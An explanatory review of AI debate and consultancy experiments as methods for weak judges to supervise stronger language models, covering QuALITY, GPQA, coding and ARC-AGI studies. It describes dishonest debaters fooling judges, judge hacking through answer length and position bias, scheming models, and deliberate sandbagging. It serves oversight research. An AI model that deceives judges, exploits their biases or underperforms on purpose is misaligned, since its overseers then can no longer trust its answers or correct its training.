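A 100-point rating advantage for the correct side gives 64% accuracy, and the 76% in the table corresponds to about 200 points. If a change in prompting raised a model's rating by 50 points on both sides, neither the advantage nor the judge's accuracy would change. Accuracy can rise only if the correct side gains more than the wrong side, and the conclusion that truth benefits more than falsehood from added persuasiveness rests on this. The growing advantage and the rising accuracy are therefore largely the same finding measured twice, although the second measurement used new questions.

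In consultancy, optimisation helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selecting among many samples could improve the dishonest side more. The line they drew through the consultancy results is a little misleading, because they added a point where consultants always win and accuracy is 50%, which is correct by definition but was not observed.

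### Does persuasion favour the truth?

The correlation between rating and accuracy covers several models and several levels of optimisation, so part of it shows only that GPT-4-Turbo debates are more useful to a judge than GPT-3.5-Turbo debates. A more capable model may read the story better and find the right quotation more often. When Khan and colleagues looked at best-of-N alone, accuracy still rose with *N*, but they could test this only over a narrow range of skill. They report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after best-of-16, and suggest that the cause may be their use of a more random sampling setting at best-of-32. In the tournament results, the plateau comes even earlier, since GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 won 50.4% of debates against itself at best-of-8, a margin well within sampling error.

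Selection showed little sign of helping human judges. In the trials before the final test, people judging fixed debates between GPT-4 models were right between 86% and 92% of the time, and the first of those trials used no selection. In the final test, which used best-of-16, people were right 88% of the time. The trials used different questions, which could hide a small improvement. In a further trial with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, people were less accurate than with any of the GPT-4 models. This again shows a benefit from better models rather than from choosing more persuasive arguments. People also did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart, so a debater that model judges rate highly may not persuade people.

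Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. After that, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got clearly worse. Debaters cannot reply to each other in the first round, so later rounds should have helped if judges benefited mainly from seeing lies refuted, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. The correct side's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come mainly from having better evidence to quote at the start. In a separate test, model judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

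Longer debates would presumably help more if the honest debater used the extra rounds to present new evidence, but the debaters often repeated quotations. In consultancy, more rounds did raise accuracy, perhaps because repeated questioning made the model judge less likely to accept the consultant's claims.

Letting the judge ask questions didn't help in debate either. Human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and model judges were less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo asked questions during the debate. This conflicts with informal trials by Michael and colleagues, in which debates without questions left judges confused. The model debaters' prompts, which included instructions to give context for a reader who hadn't seen the story, may explain some of the difference.

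A persuasive argument can also win by exploiting a model judge's systematic errors. Researchers call this judge hacking. Khan and colleagues found several such errors. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer arguments higher. Judges sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the labels A and B and the order of the arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo could do so while remaining more than 98% confident. With an early prompt, the judge also trusted false quotations as much as verified ones, even though the software had marked the false ones.

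The researchers dealt with each of these by hand. They set a word limit for arguments, had the judge read each debate in both orders, and rewrote the prompt until the judge discounted unverified quotations. Without the word limit, the tournament would have rewarded long-windedness, and a rising rating would have been a less reliable sign of better evidence. Prompts still affect such comparisons in newer work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate beat consultancy for three of five model pairings, and in one comparison a simpler judge prompt reduced the gap to 7.3 points by making consultancy more accurate.

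The benefit of best-of-N also depended on which model selected the arguments. When GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, selected them and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater skill. This could mean an argument chosen to persuade one judge is less useful to another. But GPT-4-Base was strongly biased towards answer A, so it may just have been bad at selecting arguments.

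The debaters may have been better at defending the correct answer because they believed it. GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so on most questions the model assigned to the wrong side was arguing against its own view. Some models conceded when assigned a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If so, belief would favour the wrong answer on questions the model gets wrong. The QuALITY results can't show whether the advantage came from truth or belief, because the model's beliefs and the answer key almost always agree.

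Best-of-16 sampling can only choose among arguments that the model already writes fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare style of argument common if it wins, even by misleading the judge. Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence about debates between optimal players. They also tried light training, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by winning human debaters, but the model still lost to Claude 2.0. Their experiments therefore show that moderate selection for persuasiveness didn't reduce the accuracy of judges who could check quotations, but they give little indication of what much stronger optimisation would do.

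### Repeating the experiment

Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reran the experiment with the original code for about $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role on 40 questions, without best-of-N selection. The judge answered 40% of the questions correctly unaided, 82.5% after a debate, 75% after a debate in which it asked questions, and 85% with the full story. Because the code and dataset were the same, the replication shows that the basic result is repeatable but does not test the design. With 40 questions, the margin of error on the debate figure is about 12 points either way, so the replication cannot show whether best-of-16 would have helped.

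Fleming also reports that the judge believed 39 of 40 honest consultants and 27 of 40 dishonest ones, an accuracy of 65% (the write-up gives 57.5% because of an arithmetic error). These figures suggest a simpler reason why better consultants hurt accuracy. If the judge already believes nearly every honest consultant, extra persuasiveness can hardly help the honest ones but can still help the dishonest ones, so accuracy will fall even if persuasion has no special tendency to favour falsehood.

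*Debate with Sandbagging* repeated the comparison with newer models, but with only 15 questions and a single run. GPT-4.1-mini judged more accurately when the stronger GPT-5-mini debated than when GPT-4.1-mini itself debated. Extra turns also improved accuracy, unlike in the original experiment, and the write-up suggests that the newer judge handles long transcripts better. Accuracy fell when all but one of the debaters on the correct side deliberately argued badly.

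Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimised debaters by repeatedly selecting and rewriting their prompts. They began with 35 prompts that described debating strategies in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed on QuALITY questions, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. In a run with a seven-billion-parameter model and ten questions, strategies' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.892 with judges' accuracy on unseen questions.

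That correlation probably overstates the effect. It covers all seven families, including a control group in which Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept the worst prompts. A group of very weak debaters at the bottom of the scale would produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness made little difference among the good ones. In a larger run with 100 questions, the rational strategies led for most of the generations, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Although the researchers don't report whether judges became less accurate at that point, this reversal is a reason to doubt that the trend would continue under stronger optimisation.

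The judge's ability seems to affect accuracy more dependably than the debaters' persuasiveness does. In the original tournament, stronger judges were more accurate with every debater. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a similar pattern on QuALITY, where judges did better as their general ability increased, but more capable debaters did not win more often. These results all come from the same dataset. When Kenton and colleagues tested other tasks, the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges was less consistent.

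## Nine tasks, and consultants who choose their own answer

Nearly all the results so far come from stories that the judge could not read. People who supervise a very capable AI system may instead have all the relevant material and still be unable to follow it, like a layperson with a physics paper. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps there too, using models from 2023 and 2024 to compare debate and consultancy on nine tasks. In three of them, the arguers could read a text that the judge couldn't, and in the other six everyone saw the same material. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on both kinds of task, but debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when there was a text the judge couldn't read.

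A consultant that chose its own answer would usually be right, rather than wrong half the time, so it matters how much a win over consultancy means.

### Tasks with and without a hidden text

Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. The three tasks with a hidden text used QuALITY; BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and GPQA, a collection of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For GPQA, the arguers received an expert's explanation of the correct answer. This probably favours the honest side more than a story does, because a debater defending the wrong answer has to quote from an explanation of why the other answer is right.

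Five tasks had no hidden text. One was GPQA again, without the explanations, so that the researchers could compare the two conditions on questions from the same source. The others were MMLU, TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems whose two answers were short computer programs, and logic puzzles from PrOntoQA. In a typical puzzle, the judge reads statements such as "Fae is a cat" and must decide whether they imply that Fae is not herbivorous. The correct answer came with a valid chain of reasoning, and the researchers made the wrong one by changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. The ninth task, MMMU, was a set of college-level questions about images.

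Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments in the main experiments. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For each turn, it wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the image task had no judge weaker than the debaters.

The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

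| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five tasks without one | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) | not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate also beat assigned consultancy on each type of task, although the evidence is weaker for images. Kenton and colleagues report in their main text that consultancy did significantly worse than debate on the image task, but in an appendix they list that task as an exception to the significant differences. With the newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate's lead over consultancy was less consistent.

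On tasks with a hidden text, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text, so a supervisor who could give the judge the text would not need a debate. The hidden text stands in for knowledge that nobody can hand over, such as years of training in chemistry. The tasks without a hidden text test that kind of knowledge gap more directly.

Kenton and colleagues think we can learn little about those tasks from two of the four judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability for debate to close, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. The researchers interpret the results for the other two, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, as showing a small benefit or none. Even the small benefit is uncertain. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference as significant as GPT-3.5's in at least one of four judges about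 one time in seven.

Setting Gemma 7B aside is reasonable, but it raises a problem for using debate in practice. If a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate, supervisors need a way to tell whether they are strong enough themselves, and the main evidence that Gemma 7B was too weak is that debate didn't help it.

### Refutations the judge didn't use

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to use this. Even if the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie is true of the debaters, that doesn't help a judge who can't follow the refutation.

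The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that made its answer defensible. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more, the judge let the dishonest debater draw attention to only part of the question. One was another logical error by the judge, and one involved a question that needed outside information the judge couldn't verify.

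Most changes to the procedure made little difference. Accuracy didn't change significantly when the researchers cut debates from three rounds to one or let the second debater see the first one's argument before replying. It also didn't drop much when they stopped selecting the best of four drafts. Kenton and colleagues regard the results on rounds and drafts as mildly discouraging for training, which draft selection approximates with less compute.

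Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, so some practice at judging might let debate beat direct answers. Either explanation would mean that these experiments underestimate debate, but the results don't directly support either one.

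### Stronger debaters, slightly more accurate judges

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive, as Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without draft selection. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings using a divisor of 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 61% instead of 64%.

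On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts. On tasks without a hidden text, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. This is probably because a judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters tell it.

Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with the debaters' overall rating, but Kenton and colleagues found at most slight growth on tasks with a hidden text and no clear trend on the others. Selecting among drafts seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

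The ratings may be slightly distorted. GPT-3.5 scored lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspect that judges from the Gemini family prefer arguments written by related models. With so few debaters, one inaccurate rating can noticeably change the trend. Still, the results give little sign that persuasiveness improves accuracy when the debaters have no text that the judge can't see.

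### Letting the consultant choose

All these comparisons used consultants who were assigned an answer to defend. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should instead compare debate with a consultant that picks its own answer. In his version, an expert model chooses a side and justifies it. A non-expert then estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the expert is trained with this estimate as its reward. After training, the expert's choice is the final answer, and the non-expert is no longer needed.

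When a model chooses which answer to defend, training rewards it only for being convincing. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, a model that knows this can earn the most reward only by arguing for the truth. This incentive applies even if the model is scheming, that is, deliberately trying to subvert its supervision, so letting a model that might be scheming choose may be less reckless than it seems.

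Suppose judges believe the best honest argument on some question 70% of the time and the best dishonest one 55% of the time. In assigned consultancy, accuracy is ½(0.70 + 0.45), or 57.5%. In open consultancy, a fully trained expert always picks the true side, so accuracy is 100%. If the two percentages are swapped, accuracy is 42.5% in assigned consultancy and zero in open consultancy. So in open consultancy, even a small advantage in persuasiveness moves accuracy to 100% or zero, depending on which side has it.

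Roger argues that the method can even beat debate when judges are erratic. In one of his toy models, how convincing each argument is varies randomly around an average that is slightly higher for the truth. If the averages differ by a fifth of the standard deviation, the true side wins a single debate only about 56% of the time. An open consultant can't predict the random part, so it always does better on average by choosing the truth. The model assumes that putting the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic.

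Roger also sees an advantage for open consultancy on questions that take a long calculation. An expert with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result would contradict the answer it has to defend. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose its answer. Roger gave a trained open consultant a 70% chance of beating both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% chance on GPQA.

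Akbir Khan, the first author of the QuALITY experiments with language models, disputed the premise that truth is more convincing in a consultancy. He pointed out that he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept whichever one they saw alone, but in a debate the judge must compare them and choose. If Khan is right about such questions, it would be wrong to rely on the favourable case in the example above, and a scheming consultant would do the most damage on the questions judges are least able to assess.

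In another reply to Roger, a researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments argued that the fair comparison for open consultancy was open debate, where the debater also chooses its answer. A model trained through debate, the researcher said, would choose the answer it expected to win with, then defend it against the next most promising one.

### When the arguer has chosen wrongly

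Kenton and colleagues compared the two without the training Roger had proposed, and they reused their existing transcripts instead of running new sessions. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked the question directly. For open debate, they kept every debate and labelled the debater whose answer Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen as the protagonist. Overall accuracy is therefore essentially the same in open debate as in ordinary debate.

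The results below are corrected. In the first version, the team had accidentally used the weak judge's direct answer instead of the consultant's to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. They found the bug after Roger noticed that weak judges seemed to do worse than if they had simply trusted the consultant. The correction raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly that of the consultant's own direct answers, above their accuracy in open debate.

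Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of the image questions. Judges agreed with the consultant at least as often as with the protagonist in a debate, and usually more often. On tasks with a hidden text, this made them more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

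Whether judges were more accurate in debate or open consultancy depended on whether the arguer had chosen the right answer. When it had, judges were somewhat more accurate in open consultancy, because no opponent was there to talk them out of that answer. When it had chosen wrongly, they were much more accurate in debate. In consultancy, judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong.

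A little algebra shows how these two effects combine. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant is right, *a* the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *b* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A judge who always believes the consultant has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and so scores *q*. To score higher, a judge must gain more by catching wrong answers than it loses by rejecting right ones. When *q* is 84%, a judge who rejects 5% of the right answers must catch more than 26% of the wrong ones to score above 84%.

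Blind trust is thus hard to beat on accuracy, but it is useless for training because it rewards a model's mistakes as much as its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore care most about cases where the stronger model is wrong, and open debate did better in those cases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that even this untrained form of open consultancy has been difficult to beat reliably.

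### Where consultancy overtakes debate

The human experiment of 2023 makes it possible to estimate how often a consultant must be right before consultancy matches debate. Judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant was dishonest. Since their overall accuracy was 74% with an even split, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If the consultant is right with probability *q*, then

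accuracy = 0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.28*q*.

The formula gives the observed 74% accuracy at *q* = 0.5 and matches debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86. If the consultants had argued for what they believed, they would have matched the answer key about 92.5% of the time (*q* = 0.925). The formula then predicts an accuracy of about 86%, slightly better than debate.

By the same formula, once *q* is above about 0.83, a judge would be more accurate believing the consultant every time than evaluating the arguments. So consultancy catches up with debate because the consultant is reliable, and by that point the judge's scrutiny is already lowering accuracy. Judges who knew how reliable the consultant was would presumably trust it more, which would raise accuracy further but mean that they supervised even less.

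The calculation also favors consultancy because it assumes that judges would still catch 60% of wrong answers. The experimenters had assigned those wrong answers at random, across easy and difficult questions. A consultant that chooses its own answer will make most of its errors on difficult questions, where the judge is also more likely to be fooled. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse in open than in assigned consultancy when consultants defended wrong answers, but about equally well when they defended correct ones. If judges caught only 40% of such errors in the human experiment, the consultant would have to be right about 92% of the time to match debate, and most of its predicted lead would disappear.

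Training could change the numbers too. The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a consultant rewarded for convincing people may get better at defending wrong answers or choose them more often. Wen and colleagues found something close to this on QuALITY, where RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate.

Roger observes that ordinary RLHF is almost the same procedure as open consultancy, so that result counts against expecting open consultancy to produce honesty automatically. It doesn't refute his argument, because the argument requires an expert that knows which side is easier to defend, and Wen and colleagues' small model may often not have known the right answer.

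When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges did better when it was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). By the same calculation, accuracy would be 0.87 − 0.13*q*, which oddly would fall as the consultant became more reliable. All of these break-even points are approximate, because a judge who expected the truth would probably behave differently from one looking for lies.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

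Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% on those problems without any supervision.

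Assigned consultancy avoids this problem, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider it too weak a baseline. If debate beats it, that shows that a judge does better by always hearing both sides than by hearing only the wrong side half the time. When a text is hidden from the judge, the judge's unaided answer isn't a good baseline for accuracy either, since debate gives the judge information it otherwise wouldn't have.

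They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and *p*𝒻 the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the model argue for that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻.

If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. If the judge believes both equally, the ASD is zero, and the model gains nothing by being truthful. If the ASD is negative, the model does better by lying. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero however accurate its answers are.

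The two probabilities in a consultancy come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to one. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we score, so *p*𝒻 is 1 − *p*ₜ. The ASD therefore measures much the same thing as the judge's accuracy in debate, and the two measures diverge only for other protocols.

We can apply the idea roughly to the human experiment by treating the share of judges who believed an answer as a probability. Human consultants convinced 88% of judges when honest and 40% when dishonest, which gives an ASD of about 0.79. Human debaters convinced 84% and 16%, which gives about 1.66. By this measure, debate rewarded honesty about twice as much, and the comparison avoids the arbitrary even split because it doesn't depend on how often the consultant is right. With GPT-4 arguing, however, the figures are about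 1.27 for debate and 1.74 for consultancy. A protocol can also score well merely because the models in the test lie badly.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the experts were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator that the judge lacked. In practice the researchers used a score based on squared errors instead of the logarithm, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability.

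Debate rewarded honesty most. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, a baseline that rewards a model for agreeing with whatever the judge already believes. It also did worse than showing the judge a single argument with no chance to ask questions. The researchers conclude that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. This is the opposite of what one would hope from giving the judge more control, but it may not generalise because the experiment used one small judge model and one easy dataset.

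The average ASD can also be well above zero even when lying is the better strategy on some questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on models following instructions to argue truthfully or deceptively, and that a model that had learned deception through training might deceive much better than one following a prompt. This limitation also affects the accuracy experiments.

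### What a win over consultancy is worth

The researcher who defended assigned roles in reply to Roger had never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to answer questions. The even split between right and wrong answers was meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from a protocol, which is harder to measure when the judge can do well by simply trusting the consultant. The researcher added that real supervisors would probably concentrate on cases where the model might be wrong, which would bring the odds of a correct answer back towards even.

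This is a good defence of assigned roles as a worst-case test. Supervision exists to handle experts who defend falsehoods, and the even split makes that situation common enough to study. But random assignment doesn't quite produce the worst case, because many of the assigned falsehoods are easy to expose. The errors a capable model makes on its own, or the lies it would choose to tell, are likely to be harder to catch.

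Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy therefore shows that an opponent helps a judge resist an expert who is defending a false answer. Open debate's better performance when the arguer has chosen the wrong answer supports the same conclusion. These results don't show that debate gives more accurate answers than a model that is usually right. On the tasks without a hidden text, debate gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

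Kenton and colleagues only prompted their debaters and consultants, so they did not test whether debate would keep a model honest during training. Researchers have since tested training directly, including in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

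## Code and logic problems where both arguers can be wrong

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers supplied two answers and made sure that one was correct, so a judge who caught one arguer in an error could infer that the other was right. In real supervision, two models that write their own answers to a hard problem may both be wrong. Two studies from 2026, with the same lead authors, therefore let models write their own answers to programming and logic problems. Debate usually made judges less accurate than consultancy did in the first study, but more accurate for three of five pairs of models in the second.

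The judge now decides whether each answer is correct instead of choosing between two options, and it can accept or reject all of them. A judge that accepts every answer is right as often as the models are, so 50% is no longer the baseline.

### When both arguers are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments with two pairs of models. GPT-5-mini argued before a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B argued before Qwen3-4B. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench+, which uses automated tests to check short Python functions. The logic tasks came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles where the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

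In half the comparisons, two copies of the stronger model each wrote a solution and then argued about both. In the other half, one copy wrote a solution and another criticized it. The matching consultancies used the same solutions but had no exchange between the arguers. The judge also saw the solutions without arguments. Each setup ran once with ordinary speeches and once with the best of four speeches, giving 16 comparisons.

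Across 16 comparisons, debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11, tied in four and more accurate in one. The exception was on ARC-AGI, with GPT-5-mini, a critic and best-of-four speeches, where the judge scored 80.1% after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. Without best-of-four selection, the scores were 72.6% after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Selection helped debate more than consultancy in both critic comparisons on ARC-AGI, but slightly favoured consultancy in both on the programming tasks. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well seeing only the solutions as seeing the arguments too.

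The worst results came from programming rounds in which GPT-5-mini wrote two wrong solutions. The judge judged 62% of these rounds correctly after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Across all rounds in this format, it accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds, so these figures come from less than a fifth of them.

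Elasky and Nakasako also counted how often arguments changed the verdict the judge had reached from the solutions alone. Consultancy with two consultants changed 4.6% of verdicts, while debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the verdict worse. Even if all the others were improvements, debate lowered the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points (0.21 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.11).

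Their explanation is that a judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully fit the 90% acceptance rate. A judge who thought exactly one side was right would accept only half of the wrong solutions, so the rate suggests that the judge usually accepted both. Preliminary data from the same experiments also showed judges leaning towards calling both solutions correct. The judge may have found each solution more convincing once someone had defended it against objections.

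### Some wrong answers may have been right

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a later paper by the same researchers and Naman Goyal, attributes the 90% figure largely to faulty tests. In one task, the instructions were to write a function that returns a value for each day in a range, including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but only nine would pass the test. Both debaters' functions returned ten, and the judge accepted both solutions. Both solutions failed the test, so the experiment recorded two wrong answers and a fooled judge.

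A review of all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench found problems in 646 of them, most often ambiguous instructions. The researchers had repaired some tasks by the time of the first study, but their two accounts differ on whether that study used the original or the partly repaired collection.

If faulty tests explain most of the 90%, some of those debates worked as intended, because they persuaded a sceptical judge to accept solutions that met the instructions. But faulty tests can't explain all 11 of debate's losses. Only eight of the 16 comparisons used programming tasks, so at least three losses came on ARC-AGI, where a solution is correct only if it matches the target grid exactly.

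### One answer and one critic

The second study, published in May 2026, kept only the critic format. A stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, either agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives reasons. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its own answer with no critic.

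The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, and the logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. The gains below are in hundredths of that score.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Tasks | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Debate compared with consultancy | Answer and critique compared with answer alone |
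|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. The logic results are less precise because there were fewer puzzles. For the Opus pair, the 95% interval for debate's lead over consultancy is 6 to 26 points.

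Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, these errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points on the three successful pairs, while wrongful rejections stayed about level. The figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, which makes the change look smaller than it was. For the larger Qwen pair, only about 26% of answers were wrong, and accuracy figures the researchers released later imply that the judge's acceptance rate for those answers fell by about 28 points. Wrongful acceptances matter most in training because they reward the model for wrong answers, while wrongful rejections only withhold a reward.

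Opus 4.5 had the opposite weakness. When shown only an answer, it rejected many correct ones, perhaps because it could solve few of the puzzles itself. Adding the critic's opening speech raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 percentage points for correct answers, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

The critic's first speech provided almost all the benefit. On the successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and that speech gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second independent consultant used a similar amount of computation but did not close the gap on the programming tasks.

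### What the judge does with an objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming problem where the critic changed the judge's verdict. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to *s*. The proposer's code rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the code. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing input. The judge then checked the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the code without having to solve the problem itself.

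In another case, the critic was right that a program failed when *n* was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table of checks, listed a special case for zero that did not exist in the code, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when they compared debate with the judge's direct answers on tasks without a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In transcripts that ended in correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking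 in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Judges in the successful pairs checked in at least 78% of cases with or without a critic.

The first condition follows almost by arithmetic. On the successful pairs, judges who had read the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so their improvement had to roughly equal the critic's original lead. The second condition has less support than it seems to, because the critics in the unsuccessful pairs had no lead, and even a judge who copied them perfectly would have gained nothing. With only five pairs, and both conditions failing in the same ones, the experiment cannot show which condition matters.

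Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough. The stronger models, which served as proposers and critics, solved 60% to 74% of problems alone and judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly when checking them. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because a checker that approves every answer is already right whenever the proposer is.

The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than their visible checking suggests. In a June 2026 revision of their forum post, the researchers reported that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and concluded that the judges were probably approving the critic's view without really testing it. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may have tended to miss the same errors.

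A stronger judge benefits less from debate. When the larger Qwen model judged debates between copies of itself, consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while debate's stayed at about 0.84, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the prompt was also simpler, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate therefore seems to have compensated for the smaller judge's weakness. Scalable oversight needs this, but here the smaller judge only had to catch up with the model it was judging.

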